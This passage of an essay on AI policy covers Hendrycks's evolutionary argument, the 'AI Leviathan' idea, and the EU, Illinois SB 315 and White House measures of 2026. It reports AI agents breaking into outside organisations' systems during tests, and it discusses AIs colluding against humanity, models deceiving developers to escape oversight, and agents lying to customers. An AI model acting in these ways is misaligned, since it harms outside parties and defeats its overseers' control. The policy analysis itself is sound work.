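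By Hendrycks's own reasoning, competition could remove an artificial conscience. A conscience limits what an agent will do, so if agents with fewer limits earn more, firms will remove it or buy agents without one. It could last only if firms had another reason to keep it, such as a law, an insurer's discount or customers who insisted on it.

An AI with a good objective may still fail to achieve it when it has to work with other agents. He calls this *goal subordination*. In 2010, for example, the US Department of Agriculture was encouraging Americans to eat more cheese while another federal agency was advising them to eat less saturated fat. Likewise, if an AI delegates work to other AIs, they could pursue their own aims. Agents can also produce a result that none of them wants, as fishing fleets do when they overfish. He sees this as a reason to design institutions as well as agents.

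The most unusual of these institutions is an *AI Leviathan*, named after Thomas Hobbes's term for a state that keeps the peace. Cooperative AI systems, with human help, would band together against any system that tried to exploit or dominate others, much as people unite against a bully or a would-be dictator. Hendrycks admits that this works only while no single agent is stronger than all the rest together, and that the members might collude against humanity. To discourage collusion, he would make them depend on people, for example by programming them to need human wellbeing to function properly. He thinks this could help in the short term, but he expects evolutionary pressure to erode any such dependence, because AI could work more efficiently without people. The Leviathan would then be safe only while people kept the control it is supposed to protect.

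Hendrycks also recommends regulating AI like aviation, where an authority approves each design before it enters service. American deaths in commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent over twenty years. Aviation rules followed accidents, but he wants AI rules to come before them. He proposes withholding legal rights from AI systems for several decades, since rights would limit people's power to decide which systems spread. In the meantime, he would avoid building systems that can suffer. Above all, he calls for cooperation between companies and between countries to "extinguish competitive pressures". Hendrycks and colleagues go further and suggest public control of general-purpose AI.

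### Rules that cover only part of a market

Cooperation is hard because each competitor wants the others to accept the limits first. If Ashby's country makes only its own shops keep an approver, customers can buy from Barlow abroad, and the trade moves without becoming safer. The rule should therefore cover everyone who sells to the country's residents, wherever they work. Barlow would then have to follow it too, and keeping an approver would no longer put a shop at a disadvantage there. Exporters may still lose sales in other countries.

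Sometimes a rule in one large market changes what firms sell everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, because many companies find it simpler to follow EU rules worldwide than to keep to several standards. The effect depends on the cost of making separate versions. Suppose a developer sells AI worth £1 billion a year, £400 million of it in a market that requires a safer version, and the safer version costs 2p more per pound of sales. Selling it everywhere costs another £12 million a year on the remaining £600 million. If training and maintaining a looser version as well would cost more than that, the developer will sell the safer one to everybody. But if the looser version needs only a different line of instructions, the developer will sell both.

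A rival might sell the looser version only where it is legal. Suppose training costs each developer £300 million a year, which is 30p per pound of sales for the developer that sells everywhere. A rival that captured the whole unregulated market would spend 50p per pound on training, so its saving of 2p would not make up the difference. The large market protects safety in this example because training is expensive. If the rival can start from published weights, it avoids most of that cost and the protection disappears.

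This suggests that one big market can often determine how developers train their most expensive models, but not whether an overseas shop keeps its human approver, because that is easy to vary by country. It also has little influence over a developer that sells nothing there, even though a system that escapes from that developer's laboratory can still do harm there.

Three American states are trying to use their combined size in this way. California passed a law on the most powerful models in September 2025, New York passed one in December 2025, and Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. The three states have about 20 per cent of the country's population, but lawmakers estimate that they make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, which would in effect make their rules a national standard (NPR Illinois, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate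 risks*, 2026).

### What the measures of 2026 change

The measures differ greatly in what they can cost a developer:

| Measure | Start | Who can enforce it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU ban on systems that make intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 | National authorities and the AI Office | €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide turnover |
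| Illinois SB 315 | Some duties on 1 January 2027, most on 1 January 2028 | State attorney general | $3 million per violation |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Nobody | None |

The EU rules can change a model's fitness. They apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can demand documents, appoint experts to examine a model and its source code, and make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum fine would be more than €9 billion.

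Even a fine of that size may not remove the gain from a profitable practice. Suppose the practice adds profit worth 2 per cent of worldwide turnover each year, the Commission takes two years to act, and there is an even chance that it never finds out. The developer gains 4 per cent of a year's turnover and expects to pay at most 1.5 per cent in fines. The power to order a model off the market is therefore more important, especially for a developer with many European customers. A recall also affects retention, because it removes a version that others might have copied.

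So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and had sent formal requests after judging the documents they volunteered insufficient. By mid-October it had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. In early November it sent both companies more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic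 sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Enforcement is also limited by a shortage of staff and a possible gap in the law. The EU's new enforcement team has 38 people, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, while a report that Christoph cites recommended at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The break-ins happened during testing, which lawyers say the AI Act's research exemption covers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A Commission official disagreed, saying that the rules apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the lawyers are right, the EU cannot punish a developer whose model escapes before it goes on sale.

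Illinois's SB 315 covers more of that ground but has weaker penalties. It applies mainly to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must plan for risks from models they use only internally and report incidents, including cases outside controlled tests where a model deceives its developer to escape oversight in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. From 2028, independent auditors must check them every year, which no other state requires. But the auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and the developer sets the thresholds in it, so one that promises little can pass easily.

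The largest fine under the Illinois law, $3 million, is 0.6 per cent of revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold, and 0.006 per cent for one with $50 billion. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that private citizens can't sue under the law. Its effect on fitness will therefore come mostly from what the audits reveal, if customers and insurers take notice of them.

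The White House accord, signed by President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, is only a statement of intent. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up these terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". No law enforces the accord, and it names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

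If these controls cost money, a company that neglects them gains an advantage over those that don't. Even if each of the six signatories were 90 per cent likely to keep its word, and they decided independently, the chance that all six would do so is about 53 per cent. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord could still matter later, because it leaves open turning its measures into law. It might also make a company that breaks its promise look worse than if it had never made one.

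The Illinois law, the accord and the EU's rules on general-purpose models mainly target dangerous models and do little about displacement. A developer could comply with all of them and still sell Barlow an agent that replaces its whole staff. The rules would probably not cover an agent that tells customers small lies either, which falls under ordinary consumer law.

### Who gains from the rules

One objection to regulation is that it protects large companies from new competitors. A $2 million audit takes 0.4 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 20 per cent from one that earns $10 million. Illinois avoids this by exempting smaller developers from the audits, but this leaves a small and reckless developer less closely watched. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* points out that cheaper computing may bring more companies under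 the law over time.

If the natural-selection argument is right, entrenchment has benefits as well as drawbacks. A company with few rivals can afford expensive precautions, as Ashby could if Barlow closed. But it can also ignore complaints more easily, and its mistakes reach more people. The objection applies most strongly to public control or a very short list of licensed developers, where one bad decision could affect nearly everybody.

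Selection can also favour companies that are good at shaping the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, and later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets. Lawmakers also postponed the law from 2027 to 2028. This is consistent with the companies wanting a rule that placed little burden on them, but also with their wanting better safety and knowing which details would work. The audit requirement survived objections from TechNet, an industry group, which said that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. So the industry did not get everything it asked for, though it was also divided.

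The remaining objection is that the remedies are unnecessary because markets already punish unsafe AI. This is most convincing when customers can see the harm, and in those cases a rule may add only paperwork. But OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company's systems, and Virkkunen's remark suggests that some developers don't know enough about their agents to correct them. Customers can't punish conduct that even the seller hasn't noticed. Incident reports and audits are the easiest remedies to defend against this objection, because markets depend on that information too.
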